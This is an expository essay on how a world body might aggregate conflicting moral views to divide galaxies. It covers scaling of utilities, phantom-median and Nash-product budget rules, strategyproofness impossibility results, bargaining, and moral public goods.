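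*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes another way to override unanimity. In its example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere, scores them 4 and 3. Both theories favour the left room.

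The robot starts with 60 per cent credence in act utilitarianism and 40 per cent in the two-level theory. But it has little time or computing power, so it trusts calculations of consequences only a tenth as much as simple rules. Both theories rely on calculation to judge the left room, so their relative weights don't change, and the room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the two-level theory uses a rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to about 0.87 and the room scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore goes right, even though both theories score the left room higher.

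Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

However, the robot's reversal depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the two-level theory gave the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the gap between them would be the same, but the left room would win. Such shifts don't change the ranking in an ordinary sum, because each theory has the same weight for every option. If the weights vary between options, the body must compare levels as well as differences. If it distrusts a forecast about distant galaxies, it would do better to correct the forecast than to reduce the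 weight of the moral view that relies on it.

### Choosing a scale

Since gambles can't show whose convictions are stronger, the body has to choose how to put everyone's scores on one scale, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose 48 people score use a at 1 and uses b, c and d at 0, while 52 people score b and c at 1 and a and d at 0.

If every voter's scale runs from 0 to 1, b and c tie for first place with 52 points each, and a gets 48. Another method divides each voter's scores by their *standard deviation*, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. For the 48 voters who favor a, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. For the 52 who favor b and c, both are 0.5. Then a wins with 48/0.433 ≈ 111 points, against 52/0.5 = 104 each for b and c. A third method, mentioned by Sen, sets each voter's worst option at 0 and makes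 their scores add up to 1. Under this method, a wins with 48 points, against 26 each for b and c.

The case for the 0-to-1 scale is that everyone can move the gap between two options by the same maximum amount, and nobody gains influence by claiming to care more. It is also easy to explain. The 52 would find it hard to accept a win for option a, which gives them nothing, when either of two other options would have fully satisfied them.

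MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation gives every view an equal say over the whole range of options. They treat a view's scores as a point in space, with one dimension for each option. They measure a view's influence by its distance from the nearest point of indifference, because a voter who is indifferent between all the options has no influence. In the example, that distance is 0.87 for the 48 and 1 for the 52. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the distances equal. But this argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance means the largest gap on any one option, the same argument supports the 0-to-1 scale. The three authors prefer the standard deviation partly because a separate argument, based on each view's chance of changing the outcome, also supports it.

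They also give an example in which the 0-to-1 scale does badly. Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and treats all other acts as nearly equal. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. On a 0-to-1 scale, the lie is as bad under the absolute theory as a catastrophe involving billions of lives is under utilitarianism. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolute theory is only 0.000001 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of theories that sort almost everything into two classes.

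With both methods, options that nobody will choose can change the result. If d leaves the ballot, the two groups' standard deviations become equal and b and c win by either method. Or suppose someone adds an atrocity, e, which the 52 rate −9 and the 48 rate 0. On the 0-to-1 scale, the distance from a to b then covers only a tenth of the range for the 52, so a wins with about 95 points to 52. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay, every efficient scaling method without a dictator is vulnerable both to irrelevant options and to lying.

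The body can reduce this problem by setting the scale before it draws up the ballot, using a wide range of possible futures. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend something similar for moral theories. If the theories are rescaled for each decision, the method can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. A fixed scale avoids this and allows some decisions to count as more important than others under a given theory. But it is much harder to use, because someone has to decide which futures belong on the list and how likely each is to come up. Scaling by standard deviation also remains open to Gustafsson's objection to the Borda count, which concerns series of choices.

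Another approach is to measure strength of preference in a natural unit. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* revives the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest difference a person can notice. Someone who can distinguish 50 levels between the worst and best outcomes would then have five times the weight of someone who can distinguish only ten. This unit is at least based on a fact about people, but it would give more weight to voters who make finer distinctions, even if they don't care more.

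Equal say is itself open to question. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a half-serious religion that teaches people to take it easy. Scaling gives the two equal influence, although much more seems to be at stake if Singer is right. This is a good objection when one person is weighing theories, since a theory can't be treated unfairly. It is weaker when people are voting, because they can complain of unfairness if the body decides that their convictions matter less.

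### Views that refuse an exchange rate

Some moral views assign infinite values, which cannot be put on a finite scale. If scores are added without scaling, one voter in eight billion who regards settling other galaxies as infinitely bad decides the result. More sophisticated arithmetic doesn't help much. Baker considers a number system in which equal infinities cancel out instead of giving an undefined result, but any ordinary fraction of an infinite value is still larger than every finite value, so a view with infinite stakes would outweigh all the finite ones.

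The product instead gives such voters an effective veto, because a single score of zero makes an option's whole product zero. If every option gets a zero from at least one voter, every product is zero and the formula can't choose between them. Moore and colleagues avoided this by setting the lowest score at 1, but if the world body did the same, it would be telling some voters that no option is as bad as they think.

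A 0-to-1 scale removes both powers, but it can also give most of a voter's view almost no weight. Suppose a voter thinks W is forbidden and has an ordinary preference for N over C. She might represent the prohibition with a very large penalty, scoring W at −10¹⁰⁰, C at 0 and N at 10. After scaling, W is at 0, N is at 1, and C is only about 10⁻⁹⁹ below 1. She has a full vote against W but almost no influence on the choice between C and N. The same happens to someone with a *lexical priority*, who ranks futures by how little torture they contain and considers their beauty only to break ties. Her views on beauty count for almost nothing, even when all the serious options are free of torture.

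If W drops out, the body could rescale the remaining options to restore her influence, but rescaling for each decision can produce cycles. The body could instead hold one vote on prohibitions and another on everything else, each with its own scale. She would then have a full say in both, but so would people who see no reason to separate the questions. The body would also have to decide how much support a prohibition needs.

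Goods can also be *incommensurable*, meaning there is no correct rate at which to trade one for another. Suppose a voter cares about human community and untouched nature. She scores option C at 10 for community and 2 for nature, and option N at 1 for community and 10 for nature. If nature has a weight of w and community has 1 − w, C scores 10 − 8w and N scores 1 + 9w, so N scores higher when w is above 9/17, or about 0.53. She may be able to say only that w is between 0.3 and 0.7. The body could test the whole range. If the same option wins the collective vote throughout, her uncertainty doesn't affect the outcome.

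MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively suggest treating such goods like rival theories and scaling them to have equal influence. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* defends the possibility of combining even goods measured on different types of scale, but its argument is compatible with many ways of doing so. Counting the voter as neutral between C and N would be simpler but inaccurate. If she were neutral, any small improvement to C would make her prefer it, but someone who has no exchange rate between community and nature may remain undecided after the improvement.

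## Dividing resources in proportion to support

The rules in the last two sections pick one use for all the resources, so voters who lose get nothing. If the world body divides the resources instead, W could get 40 per cent of the galaxies, C 35 per cent and N 25 per cent, the same as their shares of first choices. The cycle between W, C and N then does no harm, because no option has to beat the others. Listing biological and digital versions of W separately on the ballot also makes no difference, since their 22 and 18 per cent still add up to 40.

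Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, argue that choosing a single outcome is unfair on its face when a mixture is possible. They are thinking of small, frequent decisions, such as how a public television station divides its airtime between languages, and they accept that a single outcome is the usual ideal in rare, high-stakes votes. The vote on the galaxies is rare and has very high stakes, but a mixture is possible because galaxies are at least as easy to divide as airtime.

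Letting voters propose divisions does not guarantee a proportional result. Suppose each voter submits an ideal division, and everyone in the example wants 100 per cent for their first choice. The *distance* between two divisions is the sum of the differences in each use's share. One natural rule picks the division with the smallest total distance from the ballots. If W gets everything, its 40 supporters are at distance 0 and the other 60 voters are each at distance 200, for a total of 12,000. The proportional division has a total of 40 × 120 + 35 × 130 + 25 × 150 = 13,100, so the rule ranks it below giving W everything. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* that if 100 voters wanted the whole budget spent on one use and 99 wanted it spent on another, the same rule would give everything to the first.

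They call a rule *proportional* if, whenever each voter wants everything to go to a single use, each use's share of the resources equals its share of the voters. This requirement is weak because it doesn't apply when any voter wants a mixture.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Averaging the ballots is proportional and easy to explain. It has the same effect as giving each voter an equal share of the budget to spend as they like (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024, *Truthful Budget Aggregation*). But it rewards voters who exaggerate.

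Suppose four voters want 90, 60, 20 and 10 per cent of the resources to go to a particular use. Averaging their ballots gives it 45 per cent. The second voter wants 60, so she can do better by claiming to want 100, which raises the average to 55. If the others exaggerate too, the first voter also claims 100 and the last two claim 0. The average is then 50, and no voter can bring it closer to the share they want by changing their own ballot, but the ballots no longer show what share anybody wants.

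*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) cites a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann that compared averaging with a rule based on medians. Under averaging, most ballots moved towards the extremes. Under the median rule, participants often voted sincerely, even though they could still lose by doing so.

### Phantom medians

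Voters can't shift an ordinary median in their favor by exaggerating, but the median doesn't reflect the size of minorities. If 60 voters want a use to get none of the resources and 40 want it to get all of them, the median is 0. Moulin solved this by adding *phantoms*, fixed ballots that no voter casts, and taking the median of all the ballots together.

With four voters, the body can place five phantoms at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The nine ballots in order are 0, 10, 20, 25, **50**, 60, 75, 90 and 100, and the middle one is 50. If the second voter claims 100 instead of 60, her ballot is still above the middle one, so the result stays at 50. If she claims 30, the result falls to 30, which is further from what she wants. No ballot she could cast would bring the result closer to 60.

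The four voters reached the same result when they all exaggerated under averaging. The phantoms have the same effect as that exaggeration, so the voters can vote honestly.

Evenly spaced phantoms give a use the largest share x such that at least x per cent of voters want it to have x per cent or more. Here, half the voters want the use to have at least 50 per cent. If 40 voters out of 100 want it to have everything and the rest want it to have nothing, it gets 40 per cent. For two uses, Freeman and colleagues proved that this is the only proportional and strategyproof rule that also treats voters equally and whose result never jumps when a ballot changes slightly.

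The phantom median can still be far from the average. If half the voters want a use to get everything and the other half want it to get 50 per cent, the average is 75 per cent but the phantom median is 50. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that with two uses the gap is never larger than 25 points, and that no strategyproof rule guarantees a smaller one. Averaging would give 75 per cent only if the second half voted honestly, and they could bring the result closer to the 50 per cent they want by asking for less.

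### From two uses to many

With three or more uses, separate medians may not add up to 100 per cent. Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms. All the phantoms start at 0, which makes every median 0, and rise until the medians add up to 100. In their *independent markets* rule, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. The table shows this rule applied to one of their examples, with three voters and four phantoms.

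| | W | C | N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 wants | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Voter 2 wants | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Voter 3 wants | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

Voters can't gain by lying, even though a lie can move the phantoms. Suppose a voter lies while the phantoms stay where they are. Each median then either stays the same or moves away from what she wants, as it did with two uses. The phantoms then have to shift to bring the total back to 100. This can move some medians towards her ideal, but by no more in total than the lie moved medians away from it. The argument works for any system of moving phantoms, provided that voters judge a division by its distance from their ideal.

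A game with tokens gives the same result. Each voter has one token for each use and can spend it on that use or keep it. Each use then gets the same share of the resources as it has of the tokens spent. Voters spend tokens on uses that have less than the voter wants and keep the rest. In the example, the first voter spends on C and N, the second on W and C, and the third only on W, because N already has more than the 10 per cent he wants. W and C have two tokens each and N has one, so the division is 40, 40 and 20, and nobody can do better by spending differently. The rule takes its name from a similar description in which each use has its own market and voters can't move money between markets.

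If all hundred voters want everything for their first choice, they spend 40 tokens on W, 35 on C and 25 on N, so the rule is proportional. It has two other properties that suit a world vote. Nobody does worse by voting than by not voting, and if two electorates reach the same division separately, a joint vote gives that division too.

The rule's main defect is that it is not Pareto efficient. Suppose one voter wants 80 per cent for W and 20 for C, and another wants 80 for W and 20 for N. The rule gives W 60 per cent and C and N 20 each, but both voters would prefer 80 for W and 10 each for C and N. Moving the highest and lowest phantoms fixes this case but not the general problem. Freeman and colleagues proved that the only moving-phantom rule that is always Pareto efficient is the one that minimises total distance, which earlier gave W everything.

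Their proof needs at least as many uses as the square of the number of voters, so it doesn't cover billions of people dividing resources among three uses. But *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) later proved that with more than two uses, no rule can guarantee Pareto efficiency, strategyproofness and proportionality together when voters judge divisions by distance. De Berg and colleagues found strategyproof rules that don't use moving phantoms, but these come no closer to the average in the worst case. For some ballots over three uses, every strategyproof rule that treats voters and uses equally, and never jumps, gives some use a share that differs from the average by a third of all the resources.

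If the body has to drop one of the three properties, Pareto efficiency looks like the best one to give up. An inefficient division can be improved later if everyone agrees, while a minority that received nothing would have to ask the winners for a share.

### When distance is the wrong measure

These results depend on how voters judge a division that isn't their ideal. The voter described earlier thinks human communities matter most but need little room, so her ideal is 1 per cent for C, 90 for N and 9 for W. A division with nothing for C, 91 per cent for N and 9 for W is only 2 points from her ideal, but it destroys what she cares about most.

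Brandt and colleagues propose measuring satisfaction by ratios instead. They divide the share each use receives by the share a voter wants it to have, and her utility is the smallest of these ratios. If C gets half of the 1 per cent she wants for it and the other uses get at least what she wants, her utility is 0.5. If C gets nothing, her utility is 0. This measure removes the conflict, because the *Nash product rule*, which picks the division with the largest product of everyone's utilities, is then efficient, fair and strategyproof, even against groups of voters who lie together.

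This result is attractive, but it assumes that voters care about every use on their list in this all-or-nothing way. The same voter put W last and might not mind much if it got nothing, but under the ratio measure that would be just as bad as losing C. Neither measure fits her, and the proof that she does best by voting honestly holds only if her values match the measure.

### Approval ballots and a hybrid use

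Voters may find it easier to tick every use they find acceptable. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) introduced a model for dividing resources using such ballots, in which a voter's utility is the total share that goes to uses she approves. In one suggested application, which is close to the world body's problem, an organisation that will have to judge future decisions by several criteria asks voters which ones matter and gives each a weight.

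Suppose the ballot includes a hybrid use, H, in which human communities settle one galaxy in ten and leave the others untouched. The 35 supporters of C approve C and H, the 25 supporters of N approve N and H, and the 40 supporters of W approve only W.

| Rule | What it maximises | W | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total approval) | The sum of utilities | 0% | 100% |
| Nash product | The product of utilities | 40% | 60% |
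| Egalitarian | The lowest utility, then the next lowest, and so on | 50% | 50% |

No rule gives C or N a share, because every voter who approves either also approves H, and others approve H as well. The utilitarian rule gives everything to the use with the most approvals, so H wins with 60 votes and W's 40 supporters get nothing. The egalitarian rule gives W half, but it would do the same if W had one supporter instead of 40.

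The Nash product rule depends on both. If a use's share grows slightly, the logarithm of the product grows in proportion to the sum of 1/u over the voters who approve that use, where u is each voter's utility. At the division that maximizes the product, this sum must be equal for every use that gets a share. The sum is 40/0.4 = 100 for W and 60/0.6 = 100 for H, but only 35/0.6, or about 58, for C, so moving resources to C would lower the product.

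Compared with giving W, C and N 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the resources, this division leaves W's supporters no worse off, and the other two groups each have 60 per cent of the resources in a use they approve of. These two groups gain because they can combine their shares to support H, whereas each would have had only its own share to put towards C or N.

Each group's gain depends on how good its members think H is. If value is proportional to resources, C's supporters do better with 60 per cent in H than with 35 per cent in C only if they think H is more than about 58 per cent as good as C (0.35/0.6). For N's supporters, the threshold is about 42 per cent of the value of N. An approval ballot can't show whether H meets either threshold, so the body would do well to ask both groups how H compares with their first choice.

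### Fair shares for individuals and groups

Researchers have defined fairness for approval ballots in several ways, from very weak to fairly demanding. Let n be the number of voters.

- *Positive share*: every voter's utility is above zero.
- *Individual fair share*: every voter's utility is at least 1/n.
- *Group fair share*: for any group of voters, the uses that at least one of them approves together get at least the group's share of the electorate.
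- *Average fair share*: if all the members of a group approve some use in common, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate.
- *Core fair share*: no group could take its proportional share of the resources and spend it in a way that some of its members prefer to the actual division and none finds worse.

In the example, the utilitarian rule fails even positive share. The egalitarian rule satisfies individual fair share, but the 60 voters who approve H get only 50 per cent, so it fails group fair share. The Nash product rule satisfies all five.

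Group fair share holds exactly when the body can split the division into n equal slices and assign one to each voter so that every slice goes only to uses its voter approves. A voter who objects to W could then truthfully say that none of her slice goes to it, much as a taxpayer might want none of her taxes to fund a war. This may matter to people who think contributing to a wrong is worse than failing to stop it.

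The *conditional utilitarian* rule gives each voter's slice to whichever of her approved uses has the most approvals overall. In the example, it produces the same division as the Nash product rule. It is also strategyproof, but it is sometimes inefficient, because voters who each support the most popular use on their own lists may miss a better combination.

### An impossibility for approval ballots

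None of these rules is strategyproof, efficient and fair at once. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suspected that no rule could be all three, and proved it for rules that treat all voters equally and all uses equally and give everyone an individual fair share, when there are at least five voters and 17 uses.

Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021) proved a much stronger result in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*. With at least six voters and four uses, no rule satisfies efficiency, strategyproofness and positive share together. This holds even for rules that treat voters or uses unequally, and positive share requires only that each voter gets something, however little. The result also holds for a weaker form of strategyproofness, which forbids only lies that bring the whole budget to uses the liar approves. A computer found the proof, which works through 386 sets of ballots.

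If the rule must treat voters and uses equally, five voters are enough and the proof is short. In a later talk on the result, *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) give the following argument for uses a, b, c and d.

| | Honest ballots | Ballots after voter 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | a |
| Voter 2 | a, d | a, d |
| Voter 3 | a, c | a, c |
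| Voter 4 | b, c | b, c |
| Voter 5 | a, b | b, d |

Swapping b and c in the honest ballots only exchanges the ballots of voters 3 and 5, so b and c must have equal shares. Voter 4 approves only b and c and must get something, so both shares are positive. Voter 5 doesn't approve c, so her utility is below 1.

After the lie, swapping c and d leaves the same collection of ballots, so c and d must have equal shares. If those shares were positive, the body could move c's share to a and d's share to b. Voter 1 would gain, and everyone else's utility would stay the same according to their ballots. An efficient rule therefore gives c and d nothing and everything to a and b, the two uses that voter 5 really approves, so she gains by lying.

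### How much a lie can gain

The theorem shows that some voter can sometimes gain by lying, but not how much. Under the Nash product rule, honest ballots in this example allocate about 74 per cent to a and about 13 per cent each to b and c, so voter 5 has a utility of 0.87. Lying raises it to 1, a gain of 15 per cent. She can achieve the same effect without claiming to like d, by leaving a off her ballot and relying on the others to support it.

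In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) measure this danger by a rule's *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a voter can multiply her utility by lying. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. They prove that the Nash product rule has a ratio of 2, so lying can at most double a voter's utility.

The proof compares everyone's utility before and after the lie. For each voter, divide the utility after the lie by the utility before it. Because the honest division maximised the product, these n ratios can't add up to more than n. One voter's ballot also has a limited effect on the others, and the product of their ratios is at least 1/e, or about 0.37. Numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the other voters' ratios add up to at least

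(n − 1) × e^(−1/(n−1)),

which is always more than n − 2. That leaves less than 2 for the liar.

They also proved that every rule that satisfies average fair share has a ratio of at least 2, so the Nash product rule is as hard to manipulate as such a rule can be. Their comparison includes two other rules. The *maximum payment* rule gives every voter an equal slice of the resources. It finds the use that the most voters approve, spends those voters' slices on it, removes those voters and repeats with the rest. The *fair utilitarian* rule also works in rounds, but gives growing weight to voters whose slices it has not yet spent.

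| Rule | Most a lie can multiply a voter's utility | Always efficient? | Strongest fairness condition in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | Yes | None |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 | No | Group fair share |
| Nash product | 2 | Yes | Average fair share |
| Egalitarian | Grows with the number of uses | Yes | Individual fair share |
| Fair utilitarian | Grows with the number of voters | Yes | Group fair share |
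| Maximum payment | Grows with the number of voters | No | Group fair share |

Worst cases may be rare, so Aziz and colleagues also ran simulations with ten uses and between 10 and 100 voters. They generated approvals in three ways: at random, by placing voters and uses in a space where voters approve nearby uses, and from rankings that partly agree. For each set of ballots, they calculated the largest gain any voter could make by lying. The table gives the range of results across the three methods for 100 voters.

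| Rule | Elections in which someone could gain by lying | Average of the largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 100% | 11–18% |
| Fair utilitarian | 70–92% | 10–17% |
| Egalitarian | 97–100% | 73–74% |
| Maximum payment | 89–99% | 29–152% |

Under the Nash product rule, some voter could almost always gain by lying, but seldom by much, and even the largest gains were typically around 50 per cent. Under the maximum payment rule, one voter could have multiplied her utility by 37. The fair utilitarian rule did better in practice than one would expect from its worst case. These figures assume that the lying voter knows every other ballot, so real voters would usually gain less.

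In a world vote, organised groups are a bigger danger than individuals, since one ballot among billions has very little effect. The guarantee gives some protection against groups, because no group can lie in a way that more than doubles the utility of every member. But with billions of galaxies at stake, a movement that would see 20 per cent of the resources go to uses it approves under honest voting still has a strong motive to try for more, even if it could get at most 40 per cent.

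The same guarantee holds for much richer ballots, on which voters report how value changes with quantity, as long as their utilities are never negative and no extra unit of resources is worth more than the one before. Such ballots are useful because proportional shares can be wasteful. Suppose W's and N's supporters have linear value for their own uses, while C's supporters have the diminishing value r/(r + k) described earlier, with k equal to a millionth of the resources. The Nash product rule would give C only about 0.07 per cent, W about 61 per cent and N about 38 per cent. C's supporters would still be more than 99.8 per cent satisfied, so they would gain almost nothing by pretending to need 35 per cent. Groups could also reach such a result by trading after an equal division, which the next section covers.

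### Where the models stop fitting moral views

In all these models, resources that go to a use a voter rejects have zero value to her, not negative value. This doesn't fit the preservationists described earlier. Suppose an N supporter gives a share of H a value of +1 and an equal share of W a value of −1. A division with 40 per cent for W and 60 per cent for H is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to her, and one with less than half for H has negative value.

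The Nash product rule can't use negative utilities. The body could add 1 to her utility for every division, so that the worst division has a utility of zero. If H gets a share h and W gets the rest, her utility is then h − (1 − h) + 1 = 2h. Doubling her utilities doesn't affect the rule's choice, so the rule treats her like someone who sees no harm in W. The section on minorities discusses such *nosy preferences* further.

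Some resources, such as academic posts, can only be allocated in whole units. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) shows that if voters may ask for fractions of a unit, and every whole-unit division can result from some set of ballots, then the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. This resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on ordinary elections. If ballots must also be in whole units, non-dictatorial strategyproof rules exist, but they conflict with the stronger forms of proportionality.

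This matters little for galaxies, because the body could use a strategyproof rule that allows fractions and round the result. With three uses, rounding moves each share by less than one galaxy, so a voter could gain only a few galaxies out of 20 billion by lying. The problem is serious when there is only one unit, as with the decision whether to launch the first settlement ships. The body could draw lots, with chances in proportion to support, but one side would still get everything it wanted and the other nothing.

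The models also leave out preferences for combinations of uses. Approval ballots are scored by adding up the shares of the uses a voter likes, so a voter can't express the view that flourishing lives are worth creating only alongside wild places.

Finally, some things have no value below a minimum scale, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee for the Nash product rule. Suppose N's 25 supporters believe that a preserve with less than 30 per cent of the galaxies could not survive its neighbours and would therefore be worthless. A proportional division gives them 25 per cent, so they would prefer a five-in-six chance of 30 per cent, which uses the same amount of resources on average. But that gamble has a one-in-six chance of leaving no galaxy untouched, and the body would have to decide whether N's supporters may risk something that nobody can restore.

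## Bargaining, trade and moral parliaments

Once each group has a share of the resources, the groups can trade. Suppose A and B each own half of every region of space, and the nearest galaxies make up 1 per cent of the total. A wants a society close to home, so 90 per cent of what it values lies in the nearest galaxies and 10 per cent in all the others. B cares only about the quantity of resources it gets. Both do much better if A takes all the nearest galaxies and B takes the rest.

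| | How much of its ideal A gets | How much of its ideal B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns half of everything | 50% | 50% |
| A owns the near galaxies, B the rest | 90% | 99% |

A gives up 5 per cent of its ideal to gain 45, and B gives up half a per cent to gain 49.5. Neither side changes its mind about what matters, and nobody has to decide whose convictions are stronger. Philosophers call this *moral trade* when at least one side trades to make the world better by its own standards.

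### Choosing a bargain

A and B would also both gain from many other bargains. For example, A could keep a tenth of the distant galaxies as well as all the near ones, which would give A 91 per cent of its ideal and B 89.1 per cent. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose between such bargains. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of bargain x to party i, dᵢ the value of the disagreement point to that party, and wᵢ the party's weight. Among the bargains that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one that maximises

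Πᵢ (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)^wᵢ.

With equal weights, this is the product of everyone's gains. The swap scores 40 × 49 = 1,960 and the alternative scores 41 × 39.1 ≈ 1,603, so A and B should make the swap.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant list four conditions that only the equally weighted solution meets. Rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the bargain, and neither does removing an alternative that the parties would not have chosen. The bargain is also Pareto efficient, and parties in identical positions do equally well.

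Unequal weights can favour larger groups, but they hardly matter in this example. If the disagreement point stays at 50 each, A and B should make the same swap whenever A has between about 1 and 89 per cent of the total weight.

The disagreement point often matters more. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which will give the winner control of everything. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists would eliminate most wild habitats to end the suffering in them. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so with equal chances each expects 50 if they race. They could instead agree to remove mainly the animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and keep some of every species. If each side values that compromise at 60, both should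 prefer it to the race.

Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get a, the best available bargain gives the ecologists 100 − a²/100. The disagreement point is 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, so the Nash solution maximises

(a − 20)(20 − a²/100).

The welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89. (Tomasik, who calculates in steps of two points, gets 34 and 88.) The formula weights both sides equally, and the ecologists do better only because they would probably win the race.

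Tomasik concedes that such bargains amount to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid this. But a body with authority over both sides could choose another disagreement point, such as an equal share of resources for each person. It would need enough power to enforce that choice, since a group that expects to win a fight has little reason to accept less than it would gain by fighting.

### When trade nearly satisfies everyone

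Forethought considers moral trade the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value. Groups can gain from trade whenever they want different things from the same resources. For example, some may want rocky planets to live on, some may want to preserve beautiful regions, some may want resources sooner, and some may be willing to accept galaxies that aliens might already occupy. People who care about the welfare of digital minds could give resources to an indifferent majority in exchange for better treatment of those minds, provided that this treatment requires few resources. Advanced AI could help by enforcing contracts and finding bargains that people would miss.

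Two groups with linear values and different ideas of the best use of resources have much less to gain. Even a perfect hybrid use would at most double what each group would get from half of the resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that a hundredfold gain would require one use that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

Linear values may also become more common, because people might adopt them after more reflection, and because rich people soon satisfy their other wants and spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they can never have enough of. An early bargain could therefore be easier to reach than a late one. Forethought makes a rough guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic values, about one in 100 people with approximately linear values would be altruists. If the other people's projects were worthless to the altruists, and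 everyone with linear values had equal resources, trade would leave the altruists with about a hundredth of what they want.

Some people would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is the total amount of available matter, getting half of it would be worth M²/4 to this person, but a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth M²/2.

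People also fail to make trades that would benefit both sides. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control could stop spending equal amounts against each other and give that money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. One reason may be that each side overestimates its own effectiveness, and another may be that donors care more about showing their loyalty than about changing policy. People who disagree about how to use galaxies could fail to trade for the same reasons.

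Distance is another obstacle. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light years across. Representatives travelling from its edge to a meeting at the centre would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decision would take as long to reach their homes. Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to divide up space is before anyone leaves.

### Goods that many people value a little

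Large groups with linear values can gain much more from trade if they have some values in common. In one of Forethought's models, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000, a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1 wherever it is, and copies of other people at nothing. Each person gets 1,000 if everyone makes copies of themselves, but 1,000,000 if everyone creates happy civilisations.

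Forethought calls such shared aims *moral public goods*. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman described the same pattern in poverty relief. He wrote that he benefited from seeing less poverty no matter who paid to relieve it, so people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

Each person would like the others to contribute instead. Someone who makes copies while everyone else keeps the agreement gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would solve this through voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to make them work. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid contributing. Taxes work better. The world body could set aside some resources for shared goods before dividing the rest, but this would take resources from some people for goods they do not value.

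A more detailed model includes ordinary goods such as food and shelter. If a person spends x dollars on ordinary goods and y on copies, and everyone together spends g on the shared good, that person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + 5 × 10⁻¹²g.

The table shows how people would spend $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Ordinary goods | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
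| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Each person values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. But when all 10 billion people act together, each dollar a person gives to the shared good comes with a dollar from every other person. If there were fewer than five billion people, they would spend nothing on the shared good.

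These results depend on the shape of people's preferences. Today many donors seem to give a fixed fraction of their wealth to good causes, however much the money achieves. If people behaved like that in the future, coordination would not change their spending. If instead everyone wanted private goods only up to a fixed limit, a dictator might fund more shared goods than a coordinated population would, since only one person's private wants would have to be met first.

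People may also coordinate on something narrower than a universal good. Suppose a nation has one billion of the world's ten billion people, and its members value national projects 100 times as much as the universal good. Cooperating with their compatriots is then worth ten times as much to them as cooperating with everyone.

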